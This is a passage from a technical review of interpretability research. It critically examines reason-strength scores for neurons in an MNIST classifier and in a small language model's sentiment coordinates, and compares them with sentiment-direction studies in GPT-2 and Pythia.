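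### Why the scale of the activations matters

Doubling every activation in the example gives weights of 54.6, 7.39, 1 and 0.14. The odds rise by a factor of 54.6, or $e^4$, and the strength is 2. The neuron distinguishes 3s from other images exactly as well as before, so any threshold classifier would do equally well with either version. Adding a constant to every activation changes nothing, because the constant cancels out.

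Rescaling the activations can even reverse the sign of the score. For example, a neuron with activations of 2 and 2 on the two 3s, and 3 and 0 on the two other images, has a strength of −0.18 for 3. Dividing all four activations by 4 changes the strength to +0.03. When activations are small, the score is roughly half the difference between the two groups' average activations. When they are large, the exponential gives nearly all the weight to the highest values, so the score approaches half the difference between the two groups' maximums, and a single unusual image can determine it.

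The scale of a hidden neuron is partly arbitrary. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative totals with zero. If we double a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and constant term, and halve its outgoing weights, the network gives the same answer to every input. But the neuron's activations double, and its reason strength roughly doubles too. Leitgeb's theory leaves one multiplicative constant open, which Hornischer and Leitgeb set to 1, but a single constant for the whole network cannot correct for neurons that work on different scales.

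Scale also affects groups of neurons, which the method scores by adding their reasons vectors. Two identical copies of the neuron in the table would together get a strength of 2, although the second adds no information. In the published version of the theory, Leitgeb adds strengths only for reasons that do not overlap. Neurons in the same layer often overlap a good deal, as Donnelly and Roegiest found for sentiment.

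### Reason strengths in a digit classifier

The network in the experiment is a modern variant of LeNet, with two convolutional layers, a hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and an output layer of ten neurons. Hornischer and Leitgeb calculated every neuron's strength for the digit 3. The strengths were fairly low in the early layers and larger, in both directions, in the later ones. Scoring on training images instead of test images raised the values but did not change the pattern.

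They note that this fits the usual view of convolutional networks, in which early layers detect simple shapes and later layers detect more abstract features. This is plausible because a first-layer neuron takes input from only nine pixels and can hardly identify a digit from them. But strengths will also grow if activations simply get larger from layer to layer, even when the later neurons are no better at telling digits apart. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it scores raw activations. Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation before scoring would have made the layers easier to compare.

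That each output neuron speaks for its own digit and against the others is even less surprising than the network's high accuracy suggests. The network's last step, called log-softmax, turns the ten outputs into logarithms of probabilities. For an output neuron read after that step, $e^{a}$ is simply the probability that the network gives to that neuron's digit. The strength of the "3" neuron for 3 is therefore

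$$D=\frac12\log\left(\frac{\text{average probability given to "3" on images of 3s}}{\text{average probability given to "3" on other images}}\right)$$

If a classifier gives "3" an average probability of 0.99 on 3s and 0.001 on everything else, the "3" neuron's strength for 3 is about 3.4. The "5" neuron in an equally good classifier would have a strength of about −2.4 for 3, because its probability is almost zero on 3s but high on the 5s among the other images. These scores therefore reflect only the network's accuracy and confidence, though the link is looser before the log-softmax. We could learn something new by applying the method to the hidden layers.

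### Changing twenty neurons at a time

Hornischer and Leitgeb tested their scores for the 128 hidden neurons with two interventions. In the first, they took test images of a digit and chose the 20 neurons that scored most strongly against that digit. They replaced each chosen neuron's activation $a$ with $m-3a$, where $m$ is the neuron's mean activation, and counted a success if the network no longer gave the original digit. The intervention succeeded on 100% of images for every digit except 1.

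In the second, they tried to make the network classify images of other digits as a chosen target digit. They picked the 20 neurons that scored highest for the target digit and set each to $m-5a$. An attempt succeeded only if the network output the target digit. The success rate was about 60% for seven of the digits and lower for 3, 4 and 9.

The perfect score in the first test is weak evidence. Nine of the ten possible answers count as a success, so anything that badly disrupts the layer will do well, and the paper reports no comparison with 20 randomly chosen neurons. In the second test, Hornischer and Leitgeb measured the KL divergence between the output probabilities before and after the intervention, and it was around 30 for every target digit. For a network that was almost certain of its first answer, a divergence of 30 means that the answer's probability fell to about one in ten trillion.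 The intervention evidently destroyed the original answer, even for target digits it was poor at producing.

Earlier work on image networks shows why a comparison with other neurons is needed. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that ablating groups of neurons that respond strongly to one class did no more damage than ablating unselective ones. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that ablating single units affected particular classes more than ablating random directions in the same layer, but the difference in overall accuracy was small. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reviews such studies and finds conflicting results, which it suggests their reliance on ablating one unit at a time may explain.

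The lack of a random-neuron control matters much less for the second test, because we can calculate the best result such a control could achieve. If someone changes 20 neurons chosen without regard to the target digit, the network still gives each image only one answer, which can match at most one of the nine digits that the image does not show. Averaged over targets, the success rate therefore can't be higher than about 11%. Hornischer and Leitgeb's average would be about 42% even if 3, 4 and 9 had never succeeded, so their score does pick out neurons that steer the network towards a particular digit. The experiment does not test whether the score picks them better than a simpler rule would, such as comparing each neuron's average activation on the digit with its average on other images.

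### Values outside the normal range

The size of the changes is a more serious concern. Setting a neuron to $m$ would be an ordinary ablation, but Hornischer and Leitgeb also subtract a multiple of $a$ to push the neuron in the opposite direction. This makes most sense for the neuron's total before the ReLU, which can be negative. Suppose that total averages −1 and is −4 on a particular image. Then $m-5a$ is 19, which the neuron may never get near on a real digit. After the ReLU, the same formula would often give a negative number, which the neuron cannot output. The formula also changes neurons that give no information about the image, since a neuron at exactly its mean ends up at $-2m$ in the first test and $-4m$ in the second.

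Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three popular kinds of intervention push a network's activations away from their natural distribution. Even copying natural values from one input to another can do this. For example, two neurons' activations on images of a 3 might always fall within a circle of radius $r$ centred on the origin. One image might give $(r,0)$ and another $(0,r)$. Copying the first neuron's value from the first image into the second gives $(r,r)$, which is $r\sqrt2$ from the origin and therefore outside the circle.

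Such a departure is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers, but misleading if it triggers a pathway that the network does not normally use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested for this in language models by restricting later neurons to their usual ranges and checking whether the intervention still worked. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range activity in later neurons. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, about 30% did on one grammar task when Liu and Chen barred the intervention from using the directions most likely to be the real ones.

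The LeNet hidden layer leaves little room for hidden pathways, because only the ReLU and one set of weighted sums come after it. If $h_j$ is hidden neuron $j$'s output after the ReLU, $h'_j$ its output after the intervention, and $v_{dj}$ its weight to the output for digit $d$, the score for $d$ changes by

$$\Delta s_d=\sum_j v_{dj}\,(h'_j-h_j)$$

An extreme value therefore strengthens a neuron's effect but does not normally change its direction. The exception is a neuron whose total varies with the digit but stays below zero on every real image. It could get a high score for 3 if scored before the ReLU, even though the output layer always receives zero from it. Raising its value to 19 would activate a connection that the network never uses on real images.

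So the second test is good evidence that the chosen neurons can push the answer towards a given digit, though the pushes may be larger than any real image would produce. A better test would use only values from real images, as in Che and Li's swaps. Based on the formula, one could also check, without any intervention, whether neurons that score highly for a digit have positive weights to that digit's output.

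Neither test shows that the network uses these 20 neurons to recognise the digit. To show that, Hornischer and Leitgeb would have had to ablate them and compare the effect with that of ablating random sets of 20 neurons. The network might still recognise the digit quite well without them, because it was trained with dropout. Dropout randomly switched off half of the hidden neurons at each training step, which tends to spread information over many neurons.

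### Other seeds, and clusters of images

Hornischer and Leitgeb also trained three copies of the network from different random starting points and calculated the strengths for 3 in each. The hidden neurons that counted for or against 3 differed between copies, so the architecture doesn't assign digits to particular hidden neurons. The output neurons had the same pattern in every copy, though the size of their negative strengths varied.

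The researchers also tested what they call correctness, which is whether the network's reasons match the structure of the world. They described each of 4,096 test images by the 128 activations it produced in the hidden layer, then used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to reduce those activations to a point on a two-dimensional map. Images of the same digit formed clear clusters. The same analysis of the first convolutional layer showed no clear clusters, but two more sophisticated mapping techniques found some.

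This result is more about the network than about the reasons method. The map uses raw activations, not the reason strength formula, so it would look the same under any other way of scoring neurons. The clusters in the hidden layer are unsurprising because the output layer can only take weighted sums of these 128 neurons and is nearly always right, so the digits must already be well separated there. The muddle in the first layer doesn't mean that the information is missing, since even a linear classifier can find most of it in the raw pixels.

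### Training a network on its reason strengths

Because the strength formula is smooth, a researcher can also use it as a training target. Hornischer and Leitgeb added a term to the usual training loss:

$$L=\sum_{d=0}^{9}e^{-D_d}$$

Here $D_d$ is how strongly output neuron $d$ supports "the image shows $d$", calculated over the current batch of training images. The extra term shrinks as these strengths grow. A second network, trained from the same starting point on the same batches but without the extra term, had almost the same accuracy (99.11%, compared with 99.12% with the term).

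The extra term improved steering. Pushing the answer to a chosen digit worked between 60% and 80% of the time for every digit, whereas six digits had been below 60% in the comparison network. The network was also more accurate under the fast gradient sign method, an attack that shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error. At a noise level of 0.15, its accuracy was 78.6%, compared with 69.9% for the ordinary network. At 0.25, the accuracies were 44.6% and 27.1%.

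A second loss rewards each output neuron's vector for pointing in the same direction as the elementary reason for its digit, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. With this loss, steering succeeded well over 90% of the time for every digit except 2, and the clusters became clearer. Robustness did not improve, which counts against the idea that better reasons make a network more robust. Hornischer and Leitgeb call this result curious and conclude that steering, clustering and robustness are related in a nontrivial way.

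Scale may be part of the explanation. A network can usually reduce the first loss by making its outputs larger, whereas the cosine ignores the length of a vector. Larger outputs mean more extreme confidence. The attack follows the slope of the network's error, which can almost vanish when the network is extremely confident, so the first network might be harder to attack with this method without being much more robust. Alternatively, the robustness may be real. The exponential gives the most weight to the images of other digits that most resemble a 3, so the first loss may have taught the network to separate the most confusable cases. An attack that does not depend on the slope would help to distinguish these explanations, but Hornischer and Leitgeb tested only one attack and list others as future work.

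### Whole digits or strokes

All of these scores depend on digit identity being a sensible concept for describing a hidden neuron. It clearly suits the output layer, but a hidden layer might instead detect parts that several digits share, such as a loop or a horizontal bar.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, show how much the features found can depend on the method used to find them. They trained sparse autoencoders on MNIST with different limits on how many features each image could use and how many were available in total, then compared only those that reconstructed the images equally well. The features looked like whole digits when each image could use very few from a very large set, and like small fragments when it could use many from a small set. Between these extremes, they looked like strokes that could belong to several digits.

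To choose among these, Ayonrinde and colleagues prefer the shortest description, measured in bits. If an image uses $L_0$ features from a set of $D$, and each feature's value takes $B$ bits, the description needs at most about

$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

bits, where $\log_2 D$ is the cost of saying which feature it is. Whole-digit features keep $L_0$ small but need a huge set, so naming each one is expensive. Fragments are cheap to name, but each image needs many of them. The shortest descriptions used strokes.

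They describe training on the images themselves, not on a classifier's hidden layer, so the results do not show that LeNet's hidden neurons detect strokes. A classifier has to tell digits apart but does not have to redraw them. The results do show that "strokes" and "whole digits" can both describe the same data well, and that a researcher's settings can decide which one appears.

The reasons method would not show that a neuron detects a stroke if the only labels were digits. Suppose a hidden neuron detects a flat top stroke and has an activation of 2 on every 5 and 7, and 0 on everything else. With equal numbers of each digit, its strength is 0.73 for 5, 0.73 for 7 and −0.44 for each of the other digits. A researcher would probably call the neuron polysemantic because it speaks for two digits, although it detects only one feature. Its strength for the proposition "the image shows a 5 or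 a 7" is 1, higher than for either digit alone, but a researcher would have to think of scoring that proposition.

The method can also test concepts other than digits, because a proposition can be any set of worlds. Hornischer and Leitgeb mention that a world could include more than a digit label, such as who wrote the digit. Researchers could label the test images for loops and strokes and check whether the hidden neurons speak more strongly for those than for digits. *In Search of Meaning*, a small pilot study by Bíla and Farkaš, suggests that the named concepts may still fit imperfectly. Bíla and Farkaš trained classifiers on each layer of a three-layer MNIST network, some to recognise visual concepts chosen in advance and others to recognise clusters that an algorithm had found in the activations. Both kinds became more accurate towards the output, but the clusters, which do not come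 with names, were easier to recognise than the named concepts, partly because a clustering algorithm groups activations that are already close together.

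## The same score applied to positive and negative sentiment in a language model

Researchers often train a sparse autoencoder to find an abstract feature such as sadness or sycophancy in a language model, but this takes a lot of compute. Hornischer and Leitgeb asked whether their score could serve a similar purpose using only the activations a model produces as it reads. They tested this on sentiment in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba.

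### Scoring 21,504 coordinates

Hornischer and Leitgeb drew 1,024 sentences from the SST-2 training set and put each into a short prompt. The prompt contained one positive and one negative labeled example, followed by the new sentence, and ended where the model should write "positive" or "negative". Each full prompt served as a world.

For each prompt, they recorded the residual stream at the last token (a word or piece of a word) in each of the model's 24 layers. This model's residual stream is a list of 896 numbers, so there were 24 × 896 = 21,504 coordinates to score, each with 1,024 activations. The paper calls these coordinates neurons.

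Most of the strength was in the later layers, as in the digit classifier. Scale is an even more likely explanation here, because values in the residual stream tend to grow with depth.

### Which sentences counted as negative

Hornischer and Leitgeb decided which worlds counted as positive or negative by ranking the 1,024 sentences from SST-2 with the SentimentIntensityAnalyzer from NLTK, a Python library for processing text. They did not use the human labels that come with SST-2. The analyzer looks up words in a list of rated words and adjusts for neighbours such as "not" and "very". The 25 sentences it ranked most negative made up the proposition for negativity, and the 25 most positive made up the one for positivity.

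A little under half of SST-2's training examples are labeled negative, so the 999 sentences counted as "not negative" probably included more than 400 negative ones. The scored proposition was really "this is one of the 25 most negative sentences according to the word list".

This affects which coordinates get high scores. Suppose that 450 of the 1,024 sentences are negative, including all of the top 25, and compare three imaginary coordinates whose activation is always 1 or −1:

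| The coordinate is 1 on | and −1 on | Strength for negativity |
|---|---|---|
| all 450 negative sentences | all positive sentences | 0.34 |
| the 25 most negative sentences | everything else | 1.00 |
| the 25 most negative and the 25 most positive | everything else | 0.93 |

The coordinate in the top row tracks sentiment perfectly but gets by far the lowest score, because it is also high on the 425 negative sentences in the comparison group. The coordinate in the bottom row responds to strong language, whether positive or negative. It would also score 0.93 for positivity, which is possible because most sentences are neither positive nor negative.

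Text length could also distort the score. The tool's negativity figure is the share of a text that it rates as negative, so the single word "terrible" gets the maximum and a long, harshly critical sentence gets less. SST-2 contains many short fragments, so if Hornischer and Leitgeb ranked by this figure, their 25 most negative sentences were probably mostly very short. A coordinate that responds to short texts could then have scored well for negativity.

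Real activations are messier than these examples, and the top-scoring coordinates may still track ordinary sentiment. This would be easy to check by scoring the same activations with the human labels and seeing whether the same coordinates score highest. The human labels contain errors too, but they cover all 1,024 sentences and do not depend on a word list.

More careful sets of texts would also help. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* uses pairs of texts that describe the same event with opposite sentiment, so the topic cannot explain a difference in activations. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* starts from 160 everyday scenarios and gives each a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, without using words such as "happy" or "sad". A coordinate that separated the good outcomes from the bad ones would have to respond to more than emotional vocabulary.

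### Flipping the model's answer

Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the scores on 500 other sentences, from the SST-2 validation set, with a different prompt. It listed two options, "a) positive" and "b) negative", gave three worked examples and ended where the model should write a letter. The model's answer matched the human label for 91.2% of the sentences.

For each sentence the model had classified correctly, they then changed ten coordinates in the last layer. They pushed the five that most strongly supported the sentence's sentiment in the opposite direction, and set the five that counted most strongly against it to their means. In the table, $m$ is a coordinate's mean and $x$ is its current activation.

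| | Positive to negative | Negative to positive |
|---|---|---|
| Five coordinates most strongly for the sentiment | $m-5x$ | $m-7x$ |
| Five coordinates most strongly against it | $m$ | $m$ |
| Answers that flipped | 97.9% | 98.6% |
| Average probability of the original letter | from 67.2% to 27.8% | from 69.1% to 2.4% |

If the correctly classified sentences were split evenly, only about five positive ones and three negative ones kept their original answer.

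This is a substantial result for a method that takes so little compute. The ten coordinates are about 1% of the layer, and Hornischer and Leitgeb had used the same formula on images. The coordinates were picked using prompts where the model was about to write "positive" or "negative", yet changing them controlled its choice between "a" and "b". So the method did not simply find coordinates that produce the two words in the scoring prompt.

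Hornischer and Leitgeb report how far the probability of the original letter fell but not how far that of the other letter rose. When "b" drops to 2.4%, most of the lost probability may have gone to "a", which would mean the model had simply switched its answer. But much of it may have gone to tokens that are not answers at all, which would suggest that the intervention had damaged the model's output and "a" was just less affected than "b".

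### Why the flip rate needs a control

Hornischer and Leitgeb report no comparison with randomly chosen coordinates. The harder digit test didn't need one because of its 11% ceiling, but that limit doesn't apply when there are only two answers, because any disturbance that reliably flips the model's answer scores 100%.

The formula for the intervention makes this a practical worry. After the last layer, the model only rescales the 896 numbers and takes weighted sums of them to get a score for each possible next token. Let $w$ be a coordinate's weight for "a" minus its weight for "b", so that the coordinate adds $wx$ to the lead of "a" over "b" before the rescaling. Replacing $x$ with $m-5x$ changes this contribution by

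$$w\,[(m-5x)-x]=-5wm-6w(x-m)$$

The term $-5wm$ is the same for every sentence. If a coordinate's mean is large compared with how much it varies, this term dominates and the intervention gives every sentence nearly the same push. The 230 or so positive sentences would then provide little more than one observation, that the push favoured "b" and was strong enough. Five coordinates that had nothing to do with sentiment would push towards "b" about half the time. Two unrelated sets, one for each direction, would both push the right way about a quarter of the time.

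The term $-6w(x-m)$ does depend on the sentence. It reverses and magnifies the coordinate's contribution relative to its average. If the coordinates had been helping the model choose its letter, this would tend to flip the answer, regardless of what they represent.

The constant term can even make the formula move a coordinate in the wrong direction. Suppose a coordinate is −1 on positive sentences and −3 on negative ones, with equal numbers of each. Its mean is −2, and it indicates positivity because it is higher on positive sentences. On a positive sentence, the formula sets it to −2 + 5 = 3, which is further from −3, its value on negative sentences, than the original −1 was. Measuring the change from the mean, with $m-k(x-m)$, would avoid this problem. With $k=1$, it gives −3, the value on a negative sentence.

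A suitable control would apply changes of the same size to many random sets of ten coordinates and count the flips in both directions. Matching the size matters because the score tends to be higher for coordinates with large activations, and changing those affects the output more than changing typical ones. If random sets rarely flipped the answer both ways, the rates of 97.9% and 98.6% would be strong evidence that the score identifies coordinates with a special role in this task.

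Even then, the experiment, like the digit tests, would be about steering, not use. It includes no plain ablation because Hornischer and Leitgeb always set half of their coordinates to the mean and reversed the other half at the same time.

### Sentiment or the letters "a" and "b"

In every prompt of the flip test, "a" meant positive and "b" meant negative. An intervention that biases the model toward the letter "b" therefore looks the same as one that makes it classify the sentence as negative.

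The choice of layer makes it hard to favour the second description. To answer correctly, the model has to identify the sentiment and then map it to the matching letter. It must have done both by the end of the last layer, because only the rescaling and the weighted sums remain. Changing a coordinate at this point can raise or lower the scores of "a" and "b", but no later step can map a changed sentiment to its letter. In that sense, the intervention changes the answer without changing the judgement of sentiment behind it.

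The coordinates may still carry some information about sentiment, since Hornischer and Leitgeb found them without using any letters. But the flips do not show that this information changed the answer.

The natural follow-up is to swap the letters, so that "a" means negative, and see what happens. Repeating the experiment with the same formula would not settle the matter, though, because reversing a coordinate that supports the current letter tends to flip the answer under either labelling. It would be better to copy real values from one prompt to another, as Che and Li did. For example, one could:

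1. Take a negative sentence with the original labels, where the model answers "b", and record the ten coordinates.
2. Take a positive sentence with the swapped labels, where the model also answers "b", and insert the recorded values.
3. See whether the model still answers "b".

If the coordinates encode the letter, the answer should stay the same, since both prompts called for "b". If they encode sentiment that the model still has to translate into a letter, the answer should change to "a", which now means negative. A simpler check would be to apply the intervention to a multiple-choice question unrelated to sentiment, such as which of two numbers is larger. If those answers also flip, the intervention is acting on the letters.

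At the last layer, the letter explanation will almost certainly do best on this test. Testing earlier layers would be more informative, because the model could still use the changed values to look up the right letter.

In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) intervened at every layer in three other small models, two of them from the same Qwen2.5 family, using 100 sets of prompts on topics such as university applications. One version of a prompt might report being accepted to a PhD programme, another being rejected, and a neutral version receiving an email about it. While the model read the neutral version, Venkatesh replaced its residual stream at one layer with the values from the good or bad news. Venkatesh then measured the average log-probability of words such as "congratulations" and "happy" minus that of words such as "sorry" and "noted".

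Good news had its largest effect 53–66% of the way through the models, and bad news 14–27%. If this is right, a test at the last layer comes long after the models have registered whether the news is good or bad. But the early peak for bad news needs checking. Bad news should lower the score, so its peak should be the layer where the score falls most. Venkatesh defines the peak as the layer with the maximum effect. If that means the highest signed value, it would select layers where the replacement did almost nothing. Most of the words on the negative side of the measure, such as "okay", "fine" and "received", are also neutral, so the measure partly compares warm replies with flat ones.

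Even so, this design has two advantages over Hornischer and Leitgeb's. It inserts only values that the model produces on real text, and it keeps the topic the same while the sentiment changes. But it replaces the entire residual stream, so it also carries over everything else about the sentence. Replacing only the coordinates with the highest reason strengths, layer by layer, would test the reasons method much more directly.

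### Reviews of *Titanic*

In the last experiment, Hornischer and Leitgeb asked the model what it thought of the film *Titanic* and whether it would recommend it, and let it write freely instead of choosing an answer letter. To make the reply more positive, they set the five coordinates that count most toward positivity to twice their means. To make it more negative, they set the five that count most toward negativity to 20 times their means. In both cases, they set the five coordinates that count most against the chosen sentiment to their means.

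Without intervention, the model's output described the film as a classic and began to summarize the plot. The positive intervention produced the claim that watching *Titanic* was "one of cinema's greatest achievements". The negative intervention produced hedges about "varying interpretations", ending with "perhaps one could reasonably say as much". This output was less enthusiastic than the original but did not criticize the film.

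That might be a sign of damage, because a coordinate held at 20 times its mean is probably far outside its normal range, and a model disturbed that badly may write vaguely no matter what the coordinate represents. Hornischer and Leitgeb do not explain why negativity needed a multiplier ten times as large. Perhaps a model trained to be a pleasant assistant is very likely to praise a popular film, or perhaps the five coordinates have little to do with negativity and change the tone only when pushed to extremes. Multiplying the mean has the same weakness as the flip formula, since it lowers the activation of a coordinate with a negative mean when it should raise it.

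To see whether the effect held up, they generated and scored 100 replies for each condition. The average score for each sentiment was higher with the matching intervention than without it. But the scorer was the SentimentIntensityAnalyzer, which had also chosen the 50 sentences that defined the two sentiments. They may therefore have found coordinates that make words on the tool's list more likely, and then confirmed that those words became more frequent.

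*Titanic* is poorly suited to a scorer of this kind because the film is about a shipwreck in which many people die. The scorer counts words such as "tragedy" and "disaster" as negative even in a favorable review. If an intervention led the model to write more about the plot, the negativity score could rise even if the reply were no less favorable to the film.

People could read the 100 replies from each condition, without knowing which was which, and judge whether each one recommends the film. Another language model could do a first pass. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* used GPT-4o-mini to label the emotion in each reply and checked the labels by hand. It also used a separate set of texts for testing, to avoid what it calls "judge–player overlap". GPT-4o-mini had helped to write those texts too, so some overlap remained and the manual checks mattered. For *Titanic*, the graders should also see replies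 written with random coordinates held at 20 times their means. If those were just as vague, the negative result would have little to do with sentiment.

The free-text experiment still adds evidence beyond the flip test. The positive intervention was comparatively mild, and its sample is fluent and clearly favourable, which an effect on the letters "a" and "b" alone cannot explain. But this result covers only one question about one film, and the evidence for steering towards negativity is much weaker.

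### Later versions and replications

Hornischer and Leitgeb write that they aimed for breadth rather than depth, and they list bigger models and harder tasks as future work. They posted the paper in May 2025 and said they would eventually release the code. The *publications* list on Hornischer's website includes it as a preprint. Leitgeb's *Curriculum Vitae and List of Publications*, dated June 2026, includes two forthcoming journal articles on the underlying theory of reasons, but no published version of the neural network experiments. There also appears to be no independent replication of the sentiment experiment.

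## Sentiment as a direction spread over many neurons

Hornischer and Leitgeb scored the coordinates of the residual stream one at a time. But a model could also store sentiment as a pattern across hundreds of coordinates, each changing only slightly between a kind word and a harsh one. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for such a pattern in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of openly available models, in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023). They tested whether a single direction captures how positive or negative a text is.

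### Fitting a direction

They began with prompts built on a template: "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The two gaps hold either two favourable words or two unfavourable ones, and the model should continue with a word such as "great" or "terrible". The simplest way to fit a direction is to record the residual stream at each adjective and subtract one average from the other:

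$$d=\text{mean activation on positive adjectives}-\text{mean activation on negative adjectives}$$

Suppose the stream had only two coordinates, which averaged (3, 1) on positive adjectives and (1, −1) on negative ones. The sentiment direction would be the difference between these averages, (2, 2). To read the sentiment of a new word, one multiplies each of its coordinates by the matching coordinate of the direction and adds the results. Both coordinates count equally, so neither is a sentiment neuron. GPT-2 small's stream has 768 coordinates, and the directions that Tigges and colleagues found in it put weight on many of them.

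They also fitted directions in four other ways. Logistic regression trains a classifier on the labelled adjectives and uses its weights as the direction. K-means sorts the activations into two clusters without using the labels and takes the line between the cluster centres. Principal component analysis, which also doesn't use the labels, finds the line along which the activations vary most. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a direction until swapping values along it changes the model's answers as much as possible.

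Tigges and colleagues compared the directions using the cosine of the angle between each pair, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosines ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, while a random direction had a cosine of at most 0.024 with any of the five directions. The researchers concluded that all five methods give noisy versions of one direction. That is reasonable for the methods that agree best, but less so for those that agree least, whose directions are about 43 degrees apart. Some agreement was likely anyway, because all the methods used the same adjectives, which differed mainly in sentiment.

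The direction carried over to other text. Tigges and colleagues took words from web pages, kept those with the most extreme values along the direction, and asked GPT-4 to label them. The labels agreed with the direction for 78% to 89% of the words, depending on the fitting method, though people made only a cursory check of the labels. They also tested 27 phrases with a negation, such as "Don't doubt it", and compared the negated word's value in the first and tenth layers. The value switched between the positive and negative sides in 78% to 100% of cases. So by the later layers, a word's value along the direction reflects some of its context as well as the word itself.

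Tigges and colleagues point out that there is no definite answer to whether the model has one sentiment direction or two, one for positive and one for negative. They also found a direction $x$ for emotionally charged words, whether positive or negative. Call the sentiment direction $y$. Adding it to $x$ gives a direction $p$ for positive feeling, and subtracting it from $x$ gives a direction $n$ for negative feeling. Conversely, $y=(p-n)/2$, so a description in terms of $x$ and $y$ fits the same activations as one in terms of $p$ and $n$.

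### Swapping values along the direction

To test whether the direction can steer the model, Tigges and colleagues paired prompts of opposite sentiment and swapped only the part of the activation that lies along it. If $h$ is the activation on one text, $h^{*}$ the activation on its partner, and $d$ has length 1, the new activation is

$$h'=h-(h\cdot d)\,d+(h^{*}\cdot d)\,d$$

This resembles Che and Li's swaps because the inserted value comes from real text. It could still produce an unnatural combination of values, as in Grant and colleagues' circle example.

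The table shows results for Pythia-1.4b, using the best layer for each method. "Shift" is how far the model's preference between positive and negative answers moved towards its preference on the partner text, where 100% means the two preferences matched. The SST test used 460 pairs of review phrases that the model had classified correctly.

| Direction | Template: shift | Template: answers flipped | SST: shift | SST: answers flipped |
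|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| Mean difference | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| Principal component | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

DAS's perfect score on the template is unsurprising because the method searches for whatever direction changes the answer. Its success on SST is more impressive because it was fitted without any real reviews. But Tigges and colleagues warn that such a search can also find a mechanism the model does not normally use. The simpler methods do not optimise for the model's answer, so their smaller effects are safer evidence. A swap along the mean-difference direction shifted the model's preference on real reviews by about a quarter and flipped roughly one answer in six.

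Letting DAS use more than one direction did not help. With three directions, it flipped only 39.4% of the SST answers, which suggests that the extra directions fitted quirks of the template.

### Removing the direction, and the role of commas

The strongest evidence that a model uses the direction comes from an ablation in Pythia-2.8b. Tigges and colleagues chose SST reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They then removed the DAS direction from the residual stream at every token and every layer, and accuracy fell to 62%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the share of above-chance accuracy lost was

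$$\frac{100-62}{100-50}=76\%$$

Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%. This test measured the language model's own answers, whereas the tests on the 2017 sentiment neuron measured those of a classifier trained on top of a language model.

The ablation made the model worse at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Its average lead for the correct answer fell by 71%. Pushing every review towards "negative" by the same amount would also ruin accuracy, but it would hardly change this average if the two classes were about equally common, because the lead would rise on negative reviews as much as it fell on positive ones.

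When Tigges and colleagues removed the direction only at commas, accuracy still fell by 18 points, nearly half of the 38-point drop, although a comma has no sentiment of its own. The model gathers the sentiment of a phrase at a neutral token and later reads it from there, a pattern they call the summarization motif. A comma suits this because a model that reads from left to right has seen the whole phrase by then. When they replaced each comma's entire activation with the average comma activation, accuracy fell by 19 points, so nearly everything at the commas that mattered for this task lay along the sentiment direction.

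The "nearly half" figure depends on the measure, however. Ablating the commas reduced the model's lead for the correct answer by 18%, while ablating all tokens reduced it by 71%, so by this measure the commas account for about a quarter of the effect.

A second experiment used short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them. Both receive an invitation, and the model has to predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous". Tigges and colleagues swapped in activations from a story with the preferences reversed, while keeping the model's attention patterns fixed. Swapping the activations for the whole phrase about the preference reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 75%. Swapping only those for the words before the comma reduced it by 38%, and swapping only those for the commas reduced it by 37%.

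The neutral tokens mattered more when more text separated the preferences from the question. When the question came soon after the preferences, swapping the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of swapping the phrases before them. With 22 tokens of filler after each preference, the ratio rose to 1.15.

Researchers traced part of the mechanism that GPT-2 small uses on the film template and found that it relied mainly on nine attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. Some heads read the adjective and the verb directly when the model was about to answer. Others wrote the sentiment to the position of the second "movie", where later heads read it.

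Any method that scores neurons requires the researcher to choose a token at which to record them. Someone who records only at emotional words will miss the sentiment information that the model stores at commas, and a neuron that seems unrelated to sentiment at one token may encode it at another.

### Neurons that write to the direction

A direction in the residual stream has to come from somewhere. Each neuron in a transformer's feed-forward layers adds a fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Tigges and colleagues compared these vectors with the sentiment direction in GPT-2 small. A few neurons were aligned with it far more strongly than the rest, and several of those had recognisable jobs:

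- One neuron in layer 3 responds to "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate".
- One in layer 5 responds to negative words after contractions such as "didn't".
- Two in layer 6 respond to turns in an argument. One reacts to "but" after "not bad", and the other to phrases such as "on the other hand" after something negative.

Tracing the "hesitate" neuron's inputs back a few steps leads to an attention head that attends from "hesitate" to the previous word if that word is "not", but not if it is "always". A neuron in layer 2 that responds to words such as "don't" and "no" also contributes.

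Tigges and colleagues call these examples anecdotal, and they did not ablate the neurons to test whether negated phrases stopped switching between positive and negative. Still, the examples suggest that sentiment can be spread over many neurons, with each one handling a narrow case and adding its result to a shared direction. A neuron for "not hesitate" would score poorly against the label "positive" because it is inactive on almost all positive text, yet it may correct the model's representation of sentiment in the few sentences that contain the phrase.

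### Comparing removals of equal size

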